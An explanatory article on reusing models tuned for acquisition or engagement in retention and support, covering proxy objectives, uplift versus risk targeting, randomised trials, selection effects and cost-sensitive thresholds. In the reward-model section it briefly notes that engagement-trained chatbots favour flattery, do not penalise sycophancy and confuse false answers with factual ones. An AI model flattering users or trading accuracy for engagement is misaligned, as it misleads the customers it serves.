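# Reusing a model tuned for one objective in a task with different stakes

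## What carries over when a tuned model is given a new job

Model reuse means applying a machine-learning model built for one task (the source task) to another (the target task). The model may predict a number, such as the chance that a visitor will buy, or write text, as a chatbot does. Its builders tuned it by adjusting it until some measured quantity, called the objective, went up. Businesses often reuse models between similar tasks, such as winning customers and keeping them, because the product and many of the people are the same. The reused model still carries its old objective and assumptions about the stakes, meaning how much harm each kind of error does and who is harmed. An objective mismatch is a gap between what the builders optimised a model for and what its users now need from it.

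A hypothetical company sells a language-learning app for a monthly fee. It has spent years on winning subscribers and has four tools from that work: a score that predicts who will sign up, a chatbot fine-tuned on successful sales chats, a reward model (a model that scores answers) trained on user engagement, and a one-page prompt with instructions for selling. New subscribers have become more expensive to win, which happens as markets saturate, according to *A Survey on Churn Analysis* (Ahn, 2020). The company now wants to use all four tools to keep its existing subscribers and answer their complaints.

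### What tuning leaves in each artefact

The model that produces the sign-up score is trained on a table of past visitors. Each row holds what the company knew about a visitor at the time (country, device, the advertisement that brought her), written x, and a label Y, which is 1 if she subscribed within two weeks and 0 if she did not. A training algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters, its weights, until the output is close to P(Y = 1 | x), the probability of subscribing given x. The weights therefore depend on both the two-week definition of Y and the mix of visitors that year's advertising brought. If the sales team also saved a rule such as "phone anyone above 0.3", that rule reflects someone's view of what a wasted call costs. The score has no information about causes, so it does not measure uplift, the change in a person's outcome that an action causes compared with no action.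 *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) gives the example of a customer who would buy even without the ad, and who scores high although the ad has no effect on her.

The chatbot is a fine-tune, a model made by further training an existing one, called its parent model, on a narrower set of data. The parent model may itself be somebody else's fine-tune. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped these lineages across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. One IBM language model there had 146 derivatives over five generations, though some were only compressed copies.

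*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes how to fine-tune a sales agent that Tannenbaum's company sells. The model first learns from 1.65 million examples to write the seller's next message given the whole conversation so far. It then trains on 190,000 pairs of seller messages from matched points in conversations. The preferred message in each pair came before progress, such as a stated intention to buy or a booking, and the rejected one came before a stall or the customer's exit. Another 34,000 examples teach it limits, such as offering only discounts that are in the site's policy.

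The labels in those pairs depend on what the customer did next. They don't reflect whether she was glad of the purchase a month later, and an exit always counts against the message before it. In support, a customer who leaves after one reply may have got exactly what she came for. Training on these labels could explain any sales habit that survives in a support chat, but how much survives has to be tested. Fine-tuning can also make a model lose earlier skills, which is known as forgetting.

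For the reward model, the company could copy the method that Irvine, Boubert and colleagues used for companion chatbots in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). They labelled each reply using only the chat log, giving it a 1 if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages and a 0 if not. A model trained on those labels then scores several candidate replies, and the chatbot sends the one with the highest score. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues instead trained a model to predict whether a user would attach a heart emoji to a reply, as described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025).

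Both signals are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the outcome that matters. The rule based on chat length assigns 0 to the last reply before the user leaves, while Han and colleagues found that hearts often go to messages that close a conversation warmly. Two reward models "trained on engagement" can therefore score the same reply in opposite ways. Han and colleagues' model favoured empathetic language and farewells and was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Labels of this sort don't penalise sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment.

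The sales prompt changes no weights, so anything it carries over to a new job is visible in its text. Tannenbaum used a template for each site that listed the allowed offers, the tone and the rules for passing a customer to a human. For the general-purpose model in his comparison, a sales trainer with up to 14 hours for the task added general sales advice: find out what the customer needs before recommending, answer objections with facts from the catalogue, propose a concrete next step. Staff optimise such prompts mostly by trying several wordings and keeping the one that sells best, so a sentence may remain because it once raised sales, for reasons nobody wrote down. Instructions can sharply change which products people choose, as telling a model to persuade did in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). Advice that suits a hesitant buyer, such as "propose a concrete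 next step", is poor advice when a subscriber has just asked to cancel.

### Acquisition, engagement, customer retention and support

People in business use these four words loosely, which causes much of the trouble with reusing models. The words refer to different outcomes, which take different amounts of time to observe, and the model's mistakes harm different people in each case.

| Goal | Outcome | Time horizon | Who bears an error |
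|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | A visitor becomes a customer | Minutes to a few weeks | Mostly the company, in wasted advertising or a lost sale; also a customer who buys a plan she does not need |
| Engagement | A user acts on an item or keeps a chat going | Seconds to one session | The user, in time; later the company, if the user tires of the product |
| Customer retention | A customer stays with the service | A month to a year or more | Mostly the company, in needless discounts or lost subscribers |
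| Support | The customer's problem is solved | One contact, plus the days in which the problem may return | Mostly the customer, for example in a missed refund; also the company, in repeat contacts and cancellations |

Companies most easily confuse engagement with customer retention. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) defines engagement as an action that a user takes on an item, such as a click or a comment, and retention as a measure of the user's active choice to use the platform at all. Platforms typically run experiments for one to two weeks before deciding whether to launch a feature, while team goals run over six to twelve months, so they are tempted to use short-term engagement as a substitute for long-term retention. Chatbot companies face the same temptation. Irvine and colleagues define day-30 retention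 as the share of users who engage with the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. To measure it, a company must keep one group of users on one chatbot for the whole month, whereas it can measure conversation length the same day.

A retention model also needs a definition of when a customer has left. *In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management* (Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues, 2017) defines retention as "the customer continuing to transact with the firm", and churn as its opposite. With a contract, the company sees the date on which a customer cancels. Without one, customers leave without notice, and, as Ahn explains, the analyst has to choose how long a customer must be inactive before counting as gone. The right window depends on how often the customer buys. Six months without a purchase is half the usual gap for someone who buys once a year and six times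 the usual gap for someone who buys monthly. The language app has a contract, but a subscriber can stop opening the app in March and keep paying until June. Cancelling and ceasing to use the app are therefore different outcomes, and a model trained to predict either could be called a "retention model".

In customer support, the usual mistake is to confuse how a conversation felt with whether it helped. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, describes a customer who wrote civilly about a refund that would not go through, thanked the agent, and then rated the exchange 1 out of 5 as "too convoluted". The scoring instructions in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) separate the two by basing the outcome score on whether the agent fixed the problem, regardless of how warm or curt the agent was. Live deployments track several measures at once, which in *Building Customer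 Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) include a resolution rate, a self-service rate and a score for whether customers would recommend the service. These are also proxies, since a self-service rate can presumably rise because customers gave up.

### Different inputs, a different outcome, different costs

Reusing a model can change its inputs, which outcome matters, or the consequences of a mistake. These changes often happen together, but each needs its own test.

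A change of inputs is a change in P(x), the distribution of cases the model is used on. Suppose the app launches in Brazil. Visitors there use different phones and come from different advertisements, but a visitor with given characteristics may be as likely to subscribe as before. If so, this is covariate shift, which *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines as a change in P(x) while P(Y | x) stays the same. If the company doubles its price, P(Y | x) itself changes, and old records become misleading even for familiar kinds of visitors. The company can test the score by waiting two weeks and counting how many visitors subscribe. If about 30% of the Brazilians with a score of 0.30 do, and likewise at other scores, the score is well calibrated there, meaning its probabilities match observed frequencies.

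A change of outcome replaces Y with another quantity, Z. For customer retention, let Z be 1 if a subscriber still pays after six months. Suppose that 30% of visitors from a free-month advertisement sign up, and 20% of those subscribers still pay six months later. Of visitors whose teacher recommended the app, suppose that 10% sign up and 70% of those subscribers still pay. The score predicts both sign-up rates correctly, in Brazil as well as at home, but it ranks the two groups in the wrong order for retention. Checking it against sign-ups won't reveal this, because its sign-up predictions are correct. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the general problem that labels in real deployments are often imperfect proxies for the outcome experts care about. The reward model can fail in the same way. It may correctly predict which replies keep a subscriber typing, but in support a long exchange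 can mean that nobody has solved the problem.

How much errors matter is represented by a utility U(a, y), the value of taking action a when the outcome is y. A sensible decision-maker picks the action with the highest expected utility, the sum over outcomes y of P(y | x) × U(a, y). Suppose the chatbot answers 95% of sales questions correctly, and handing a question to a human is worth £1 after wages. If a right answer is worth £2 and a wrong one loses £5, letting the chatbot answer is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 5 = £1.65, so it should answer. Suppose it is then used for questions about refund deadlines, where its accuracy and the value of a right answer are the same, but a wrong answer loses £60 because the customer misses a refund. Letting the chatbot answer is now worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 60 = −£1.10, so a human should answer instead.

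The model scores 95% on accuracy in both jobs because accuracy counts every error equally. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) make this point about medical models in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. They also warn that the cost ratio in use may differ from the one in training, in which case the cut-off for acting may have to change. The result also depends on whose utility U measures. The customer bears most of the £60 loss, so a company that enters only its own loss, say £5, will get the same answer as it did for sales and keep using the chatbot for refunds.

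Research on transfer learning, which studies how to carry knowledge from one task to another, distinguishes a change of domain from a change of task. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (Zhuang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) defines a domain as a set of possible inputs and their probability distribution, P(x), and a task as a set of possible labels and the function that assigns them. New inputs therefore change the domain, and a new outcome to predict changes the task. Neither definition includes the consequences of errors, so anyone who borrows the field's methods has to add them.

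### Why companies reuse models anyway

The main reason to reuse a tuned model is that data for the target task are scarce. It takes six months to find out who stayed for six months. Support ratings arrive sooner, but few customers leave them. Customers rated 5.55% of the 70,450 support conversations that Potteiger studied. The language app may have a million records of whether visitors signed up, but only a few hundred complaints with a recorded outcome.

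When data on the true outcome are scarce, a proxy can be the better choice, even for an analyst who knows it is a proxy. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* notes that analysts commonly use proxies in this situation, and that a predictive model built on a proxy target is often more effective than one built on the true outcome. For example, a model trained on a million cases of a noisy proxy can outperform one trained on three hundred cases of the true outcome.

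Cost is another reason to reuse a model. Neural networks are expensive to design and train, and Davis, Jajal and colleagues (2024), in *Reusing Deep Learning Models*, present reuse as a way to spread that expense within a company and across the industry. Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse*, write that natural scientists reuse models because they cannot afford to train from scratch. Reuse is also quick, since the company could paste its sales prompt into the support channel this afternoon.

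Reusing a tuned model often works. Much of what the sales chatbot learned is useful anywhere in the company: what the app does, what each plan includes, how customers phrase things. In *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018) say that transfer from a related task is often effective when labels are scarce, but that a less related source can make results worse. The similarity between two tasks doesn't reliably predict whether transfer will help or hurt. Zhuang and colleagues observe that a violinist learns the piano faster than a beginner does, while someone who knows Spanish may carry over the wrong word forms into French precisely because the languages are close.

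Negative transfer occurs when using the source data or model makes a method perform worse on the target task than it would without it. A drop from the old task's results does not by itself show negative transfer. If the sign-up score predicts churn much less well than it predicted sign-ups, it has still helped if a model built with it beats one built on the few hundred retention records alone.

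## When the model predicts a different outcome from the one that now matters

Suppose the language app has a well-calibrated churn model. The retention team can make 1,000 phone calls and plans to call the people most likely to leave. Most companies that try to prevent churn choose their targets this way, according to *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018). But to decide whom to call, the team needs to know what difference a call would make, which a churn model, like the sign-up score, doesn't measure.

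### Risk and uplift

The quantity the team needs is uplift. For an outcome Y and a customer with characteristics x, it is defined as

uplift(x) = P(Y | action, x) − P(Y | no action, x).

If Y means the customer stays, positive uplift means the action makes her more likely to stay, and negative uplift means it makes her more likely to leave. If Y means she leaves, the signs are reversed.

Say the app has two groups of subscribers, A and B, with more than 1,000 people in each.

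| Group | Leave if not called | Leave if called | Effect of 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 62% | 20 more departures |
| B | 20% | 12% | 80 fewer departures |

A team that ranks by risk calls group A, and 620 of those people leave instead of 600. A team that ranks by uplift calls group B, and 120 leave instead of 200. The second team therefore keeps 100 more subscribers than the first. A better churn model wouldn't help the first team, because group A really is at higher risk.

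In *Identifying who can be saved and who will be driven away* (2007), the consultancy Stochastic Solutions sorts customers into four types by what they do with and without contact. "Persuadables" are more likely to stay if the company contacts them. "Sure things" stay either way, "lost causes" leave either way, and "sleeping dogs" leave because of the contact. Many people at high risk of leaving are unhappy with the service but haven't got round to cancelling, and a call from the company reminds them. The call may also annoy them, or they may learn from it that their contract is about to end.

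A company that already has a churn model should also check whether it was trained on customers the company had contacted or on customers it had left alone. In the first case, the model estimates the chance of leaving after contact; in the second, it estimates the chance of leaving without contact. Stochastic Solutions note that companies sometimes mix the two. Ranking customers by their chance of leaving after contact is worse, because it puts the "sleeping dogs", who leave only if contacted, near the top of the list.

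The wrong measure of success can hide all this. If the example also had a group C, in which 2% leave whether or not anyone calls, calls to that group would keep nobody. But a team that reports the share of called customers who stayed would score 98% for calling group C and 88% for calling group B. Shteingart, Parush and colleagues (2022), in *ML Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes*, warn that a retention team judged in this way will shift towards calling customers who would have stayed anyway. They recommend judging it by churn across the whole customer base.

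Nobody can observe the uplift of a single person, because the company either calls her or doesn't. The company has to compare groups instead, and its ordinary records are a poor basis for comparison. If staff mostly call people who have stopped opening the app, the people they call will leave more often than the rest, even if every call helps. Choosing at random whom to call removes this problem. Ascarza's method starts with a randomised pilot on a sample of customers, uses the results to model how the effect varies with x, and then chooses which of the remaining customers to target.

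Stochastic Solutions report that the obvious way to build such a model often works very badly. It involves fitting one churn model to the called customers and another to the uncalled, then subtracting one prediction from the other. Each model is fitted to predict who leaves, and the difference between their predictions can be small compared with their errors. If one prediction is 3 points too high and the other 3 points too low, the estimated uplift is off by 6 points, which is most of the 8-point effect in group B. Specialised methods such as causal forests avoid this by grouping customers by how differently they respond to a call, instead of how often they leave.

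### What field trials found

A South American mobile operator's campaign to keep customers drove some of them away. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) describes an experiment on 64,147 customers who were spending well above their monthly plan and would have saved money on a larger one. The operator phoned 54,089 of them, chosen at random, to recommend one of its two largest plans, and offered anyone who switched a $15 credit in each of the next three months. It left the other 10,058 alone. Over the following three months, 10.0% of the first group left, compared with 6.4% of the second, a difference of roughly 1,950 extra departures.

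The operator correctly calculated that, on their past usage, these customers would have paid less on a recommended plan in each of the previous three months, but it misjudged the effect of telling them so. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher suggest two reasons. The call may have broken people's habit of never reviewing their plan, and it may have drawn attention to how much they had been overspending. The data give some support to the first reason. Even customers who turned the offer down were more likely to change plans later than those who got no call (8.2% against 6.5%), and the gap remained after an adjustment for the kind of customer who tends to accept. The data don't show whether the people who left went to a competitor.

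The call raised churn from 6.3% to 10.9% among customers whose spending had been falling, and from 6.6% to 9.0% among those whose spending had been rising. Erratic spenders also reacted worse than steady ones. Earlier research had found that falling and erratic usage both predict churn, so Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher conclude that the campaign did most harm to the customers at highest risk. That conclusion is less secure because, among customers who weren't called, those with falling spending left no more often than those with rising spending. In this sample, falling spending seems to have been a better sign that a call would unsettle a customer than that the customer was already about to leave. The operator also chose customers for the trial by their likely savings, not their churn risk, so the trial does not directly test targeting by risk.

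A company could easily have missed the damage by comparing only the customers who accepted the offer with the uncalled group. Only 828 customers accepted, and 5.9% of them left, compared with 6.4% of the uncalled group, so the campaign would have looked like a success. But the customers who accepted had selected themselves, and the harm was among the 53,261 who declined.

Ascarza compared the two targeting rules directly in 2018, using two other randomised campaigns. In one, a membership organisation in North America added a gift to its renewal letter. In the other, a mobile operator in the Middle East texted customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. Choosing customers by their sensitivity to the offer rather than their risk of leaving cut churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association's summary of the paper. Targeting the riskiest customers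 sometimes raised churn.

Those are large differences, but neither company ran the two rules side by side. The differences come from simulations on the trial data, as Grewal makes clear in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*, a notice of another award for the paper. Such simulations are reasonable when the original treatment was random, because any group of customers a rule would pick includes some who got the offer and some who didn't, so the analyst can compare them. They can't capture what changes when a company adopts a rule permanently, such as customers learning to expect the gift.

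Researchers at Amazon also found that risk-based targeting did harm, though their estimate of the gain from replacing it is shaky. *Segment Discovery* (Li, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that predicted each customer's chance of continuing to pay and messaged those who scored below 0.391. To test this rule, the researchers sent the message to a random set of customers, sorted everyone into 100 equal buckets by score, and compared those who got the message with those who didn't in each bucket. Above a score of 0.6, the message made almost no difference. At lower scores, where the company had been sending it, its effect tended to be negative.

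They then trained an uplift model on the experiment, and it selected 6.5% of customers to message. They used inverse propensity scoring to estimate how this rule would have performed. This method keeps the customers whose random assignment matched the rule and weights each by one over the probability of that assignment. It estimated a relative increase in retention of 2.35% over the old rule. A variant that divides by the sum of the weights gave 0.647%.

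The larger figure is hard to believe. It corresponds to an overall retention rate of 95.8%, against about 92.2% if the company messaged nobody. Since only 6.5% of customers got the message, a gain of 3.6 points would mean that more than half of them stayed only because of it. Even the smaller estimate requires this of almost one in five. Both methods also rank the old rule above messaging nobody, which is hard to reconcile with negative uplift at low scores. Li and colleagues ran a live test of their approach, but on a different decision, how much each customer had to spend to earn a reward. Revenue was 0.36% higher than with the same threshold for everyone.

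The value of uplift targeting depends on the campaign, as two cases from Stochastic Solutions show. One operator was European and the other American, but the paper does not say which results belong to which. At one, contacting everyone in the target group cut churn from 30% to 25%, and leaving out the worst fifth or so would have improved the reduction from 5 points to 6. At the other, contacting everyone raised churn from 9% to 10%, while contacting only the best 30% would have lowered it by a point. The second company had far more to gain from targeting because its campaign was harming most of the people it reached. Both estimates for selective targeting use the best cut-off the consultancy found, and picking a cut-off after seeing the results tends to make it look better than it is.

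### When churn risk is good enough

Targeting by risk does sometimes work. *Target the ego or target the group*, by Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Belo, describes a trial at a telecommunications company that sold television, internet and telephone service to more than a million households. The researchers built a churn model and, over eight months, put a random subset of the likely churners on a list for the call centre, which offered them deals to stay. Without the calls, 17.2% of likely churners left. Being on the list lowered that by 1.9 percentage points and raised the customer's expected lifetime value by 2.1%. When the company also listed the household's friends, whom the researchers identified from telephone records, churn fell by a further 1.3 points.

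The trial found that calling likely churners was better than leaving them alone. Because it included no other customers, it can't show whether likely churners were the best people to call. Medium-risk households might have responded twice as well. Still, the result rules out the claim that contacting high-risk customers backfires in general.

Godinho de Matos and colleagues point to the contracts to explain why calls helped here but did harm in South America. The households in their trial had to pay a penalty to leave early, whereas the South American customers could leave at any time. A reminder is riskier when the customer can act on it immediately. The offers also differed. The South American operator asked customers to reconsider their plan and commit to a larger monthly payment, while the call centre in the other trial offered them deals to stay. The two trials can't separate these explanations.

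Ranking customers by risk works if the people most likely to leave also benefit most from the action. For instance, if an action prevented one departure in ten at every level of risk, it would reduce departures by 6 percentage points in a group with a 60% risk and by 2 points in a group with a 20% risk. Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit would then give the same order. This is most plausible when the action removes the cause of the risk. Suppose some of the app's subscribers lapse because their bank card expires and the payment fails. A model that identifies them also identifies the people who would benefit from a reminder to update the card. Godinho de Matos and colleagues describe an earlier trial of this kind, with 961 prepaid mobile customers whose accounts the operator would suspend within a week unless they topped up. Free credit reduced churn among these customers and their friends.

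Risk also has a statistical advantage, because uplift is much harder to estimate. Suppose a company calls one group of 1,000 households but not another, and about 17% of each group leave. The standard error of the churn rate in either group is about 1.2 points, which is small relative to 17%. The standard error of the difference between the groups is about 1.7 points, which is almost as large as an effect of 1.9 points. Splitting the households further to see which kinds respond best makes the errors larger still. A company with a small pilot may therefore do better with a well-measured risk score than with a noisy estimate of uplift, and the same can happen with other proxies.

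The language app company could sensibly start by testing whether the call helps high-risk subscribers at all. If it does, ranking by risk is a tolerable start, and the company can collect randomised data for an uplift model in the meantime. If the call does harm, the company should stop calling those people, whatever the churn model predicts. It would also have to account for some customers being worth more than others, which *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* does by training the model on expected profit. Each result would take six months, which is a long wait unless the company can find a reliable earlier measure to use instead.

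An uplift model estimates the effect of one action, so a model of who responds to a phone call gives little information by itself about who responds to a discount. Some of the knowledge may still carry over. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026), in *Learning from Many Experiments*, analysed 140 campaigns that a telecommunications company in the Middle East ran over 96 weeks, with about 580,000 customers and random control groups. Roughly two-thirds of the variation in the effects came from lasting differences between customers that the company's usual records did not capture. The design and timing of the campaign accounted for much less of it.

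This is encouraging for reuse, since someone who responded to past offers will probably respond to the next one. But the company could identify these people only if it had run many randomised campaigns, not from the characteristics in a typical sign-up score. Ebbes and colleagues also found that customers responded less the more often the company contacted them, and that their responsiveness recovered slowly. An uplift estimate from a customer's first campaign will therefore tend to be too high by the tenth.

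### Customers won by an offer

The sign-up score has another problem when the company uses it for customer retention. The company can observe retention only among people who signed up. It can use the acquisition data to estimate P(S = 1 | x), where S = 1 means that a visitor signs up, and the retention data to estimate P(stay | S = 1, x), the chance of staying among those who signed up. The second is the right quantity for managing current subscribers, but it can be badly wrong for predicting who would stay if a different offer brought them in.

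For example, 1,000 visitors might look identical in the company's records even though 200 are keen to learn a language and 800 are only curious. At full price, half of the keen visitors and 5% of the curious ones sign up, giving 100 keen and 40 curious subscribers. If 80% of the keen subscribers and 20% of the curious ones are still paying six months later, the company keeps 88 out of 140, or 63%. A retention model trained on these subscribers correctly predicts that people with these characteristics who subscribe at full price have a 63% chance of staying.

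Then the company introduces a free month. Now 60% of the keen visitors and 30% of the curious ones sign up, giving 120 and 240. With the same chances of staying as before, the company keeps 144 out of 360, or 40%. The model still predicts 63%. x hasn't changed, but the offer has changed who signs up. The free month may still have been a good decision, since the company now has 144 lasting subscribers instead of 88, but any budget that assumed 63% retention overestimates how many new subscribers will stay.

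Datta, Foubert and van Heerde (2015) studied 16,512 customers of a European digital television provider that sold ordinary subscriptions and three-month free trials during the same ten months. By the end of the study, 48% of the free-trial customers had left, against 34% of the others. For customers who stayed beyond the first three months, Datta and colleagues estimated their value to the company over three years, after the costs of winning and keeping them. Free-trial customers were worth €101 on average, 59% less than the €245 for regular customers. At those values, a free trial pays off only if it brings in at least 2.42 times as many customers as the regular offer.

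It is hard to know how much of this the trial caused. Free trials may attract people who care less about television, as in the example. Starting without a commitment may also make people more critical of the service, so that the same person would have stayed longer if she had paid from the beginning. Datta and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using matching and a selection model. Matching pairs each free-trial customer with the most similar regular customer, judged by things like previous marketing contacts and the price on offer at the time. A selection model adds an equation for who takes the trial and allows unrecorded traits to affect both that choice and the later decision to stay. They ran two versions of each method and estimated in all four that the trial itself lowered retention, though the largest estimate was about four times the smallest.

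Neither correction is fully reliable. Matching can adjust only for recorded differences, and the selection model depends on assumptions about how the unrecorded traits are distributed. Both methods also compare one kind of subscriber with another. The data don't include people who saw the offers and bought nothing, so matching customers can't show how long those people would have stayed. To find out, the company would have to get some of them to sign up, ideally by randomly assigning different offers to visitors.

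Free-trial customers were worth less than regular customers but were easier to influence. A 1% increase in direct marketing raised the value of a free-trial customer by 0.41% on average and that of a regular customer by 0.08%. Part of this gap arises because the same gain is a larger percentage of a smaller sum, but the gain was also larger in money, at about 41 cents for a free-trial customer (0.41% of €101) and about 20 cents for a regular one (0.08% of €245). A company that spent its retention budget on its most valuable customers would have made the same mistake as one that ranked customers by risk, because it would have neglected those for whom the spending made the most difference.

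Selection also makes the sign-up score less informative about the people who signed up. A visitor with a score of 0.05 who subscribes probably had a reason the company didn't record, such as a job offer in Madrid, and that reason may well keep her subscribed. A visitor with a score of 0.60 needed no special reason. Among subscribers, a low score can therefore indicate strong motivation, and the score's relation to retention may be weak or even the reverse of what the company expects.

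The company could record how it won each subscriber and use that as an input to a new retention model. It should not assume that each channel affects retention as it did at other companies, because earlier studies disagree. Datta and colleagues review one study that found customers won by direct mail stayed for less time than those won online, and another that found direct mail gave the highest retention.

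### Health costs and social media feeds

In the example so far, the app's developers know which outcome they want to predict and can record it if they wait long enough. Many organisations cannot record the outcome they care about, so they train their models on a proxy instead. Two cases from outside customer retention show what can happen as a result.

Health systems in the United States use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and give them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used one that predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Costs are easy to get from billing records, and sick people cost more on average. But Black patients had less access to care, so the system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker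 than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the proportion of extra-help recipients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm could predict cost accurately and still misjudge who needed care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one receives $9,000 of care a year while the other, who struggles to get appointments, receives $5,000. Even a model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient higher, so improving its cost predictions would not help. By some measures of predictive accuracy, cost looked like an effective proxy for health, even though the algorithm passed over patients who needed care.

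Predicting illness instead of cost would remove this particular bias, but it would still not predict uplift, the difference the programme makes to each patient. Lecture slides from 2025 on MIT OpenCourseWare list the programme's key assumption as that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. A company makes the same assumption when it calls its riskiest customers. The assumption may be more reasonable in medicine, where extra attention seldom makes a patient worse. But some very ill patients may already be getting all the help the programme offers, and some moderately ill ones may end up in hospital if they miss a single prescription. Only data on what the programme changes could settle who should be in it. There is also a case for helping the sickest people first on grounds of fairness, whether or not they benefit most, but that is a decision about values that can't be settled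 by choosing a training label.

In the second case, Twitter, now called X, ranked posts in users' feeds by predicted engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post, share it, or linger on it for two minutes. The ranking achieved its objective. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with it than with a chronological feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether the ranking also gave people what they said they wanted.

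In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten posts the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one on Twitter.

People rated the posts chosen by the ranking slightly higher overall than those in the time-ordered feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political posts it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranking also favoured angry posts, particularly political ones, where their authors' anger was 0.75 standard deviations higher. So the proxy was of some use on average but misleading for political posts, an important category, and the overall rating alone would not have shown this.

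The effects on ratings are modest, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge limits to the study. Participants came from a website for paid online tasks, were younger than Twitter users overall, and judged their feeds at one point in time. The time-ordered feed isn't a neutral baseline, because people may follow accounts that the ranking showed them earlier.

Platforms could instead ask people what they want to see and rank posts by their answers. Milli and colleagues tested this, and the resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan. But most of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the other political side, and most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. What people say they want is probably closer to their considered preferences than their clicks are, but it is still a proxy, and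 an inadequate one for a platform that cares about civil debate. The experiment also reordered only about twenty posts per person, half of them picked for engagement, so it can't show what would happen if the ranking drew on all of a platform's posts.

The problem has persisted since Twitter became X. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch between the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users and the values those users said they held. They attribute the mismatch to conflicts within engagement itself. If they are right, a better predictor of engagement would reproduce the mismatch more faithfully.

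## When mistakes cost more in the new task

A model can predict accurately and still lead to bad decisions if the rule for acting on its predictions came from a task where mistakes did less harm. Suppose the language app has a model that estimates who would want its family plan. The marketing team uses it to choose which free users get an email offer. The support team now wants to use it to decide which customers to tell about the plan during a support chat. Both teams need to know who wants the upgrade, but an unwanted offer does more harm in a chat than in an email.

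### When to make the offer

Let p be the probability that someone wants the offer, G the gain if she does, and L the loss if she doesn't, both compared with making no offer. The expected value of the offer is pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive when p(L + G) is greater than L, so the company should make the offer if

p > L / (L + G).

Say a wanted offer gains £20 in both settings. An unwanted email costs £1, because a few recipients unsubscribe, so the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048. An unwanted offer to an upset customer costs £30, because someone who is complaining about a double charge may cancel when the reply is an advertisement for a dearer plan. The threshold is then 30/50, or 0.6. If the support team keeps the email rule, it will make offers to many people who should not get one. Here is the result for 1,000 people with p = 0.2:

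| | Email | Support chat |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people want the offer | +£4,000 | +£4,000 |
| 800 people don't | −£800 | −£24,000 |
| Total | +£3,200 | −£20,000 |

The support team can keep the model and change only the cut-off, provided it has the probabilities. If marketing passed on only a list of people "worth an offer", the list already reflects a cut-off based on the £1 cost of a bad email, and the support team can't change that cut-off.

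Verbeke, Olaya and colleagues (2021), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Causal Classification*, warn that analysts often count the same benefit twice, first as the gain from a correct decision and then, as a missed opportunity, in the cost of failing to act. In the support chat, this would turn the £20 gain into £40 and lower the threshold from 0.6 to 0.43. The team would then make offers to people with p = 0.5 and lose an average of £5 on each.

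### Why the probabilities have to be right

The rule compares p with a fixed number, so it works only if p is well calibrated. Suppose only half the people with a score of 0.7 want the upgrade. The marketing team won't notice, because 0.5 and 0.7 are both far above its threshold. But the support team will make these people an offer and lose £5 each time.

Calibration matters most near the threshold. Flores and colleagues explain that a model can be badly calibrated elsewhere and still support good decisions, as long as each person's score is on the same side of the threshold as their actual probability. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) makes the same point about weather forecasts, which need to be well calibrated at the probability where two actions have equal expected costs. New stakes change that probability. The marketing team may have checked carefully that about 5% of people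 with a score of 0.05 want the plan, but it had no reason to check scores around 0.6, and it may have seen too few people with such high scores to check them well.

A model that gives everyone the average probability is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between people. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) notes that calibration controls averages, not individual probabilities. Half the people in a group with a score of 0.6 could have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.3. In the support chat, making offers to the whole group would break even. A model that could tell the halves apart would let the company make offers only to the 0.9 half, for a gain of £15 per offer.

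Companies often judge models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen person who wants the upgrade has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Only the order of the scores affects it, so squaring every score would turn 0.7 into 0.49 but leave AUC the same. According to Flores and colleagues, AUC measures how well an ideally calibrated version of the model would perform, not how well the company's actual scores perform. It also doesn't take G and L into account, so it can't show that a rule has become too expensive. The support team can use a good ranking to choose which 1,000 customers to approach first, but not to decide whether 1,000 is too many.

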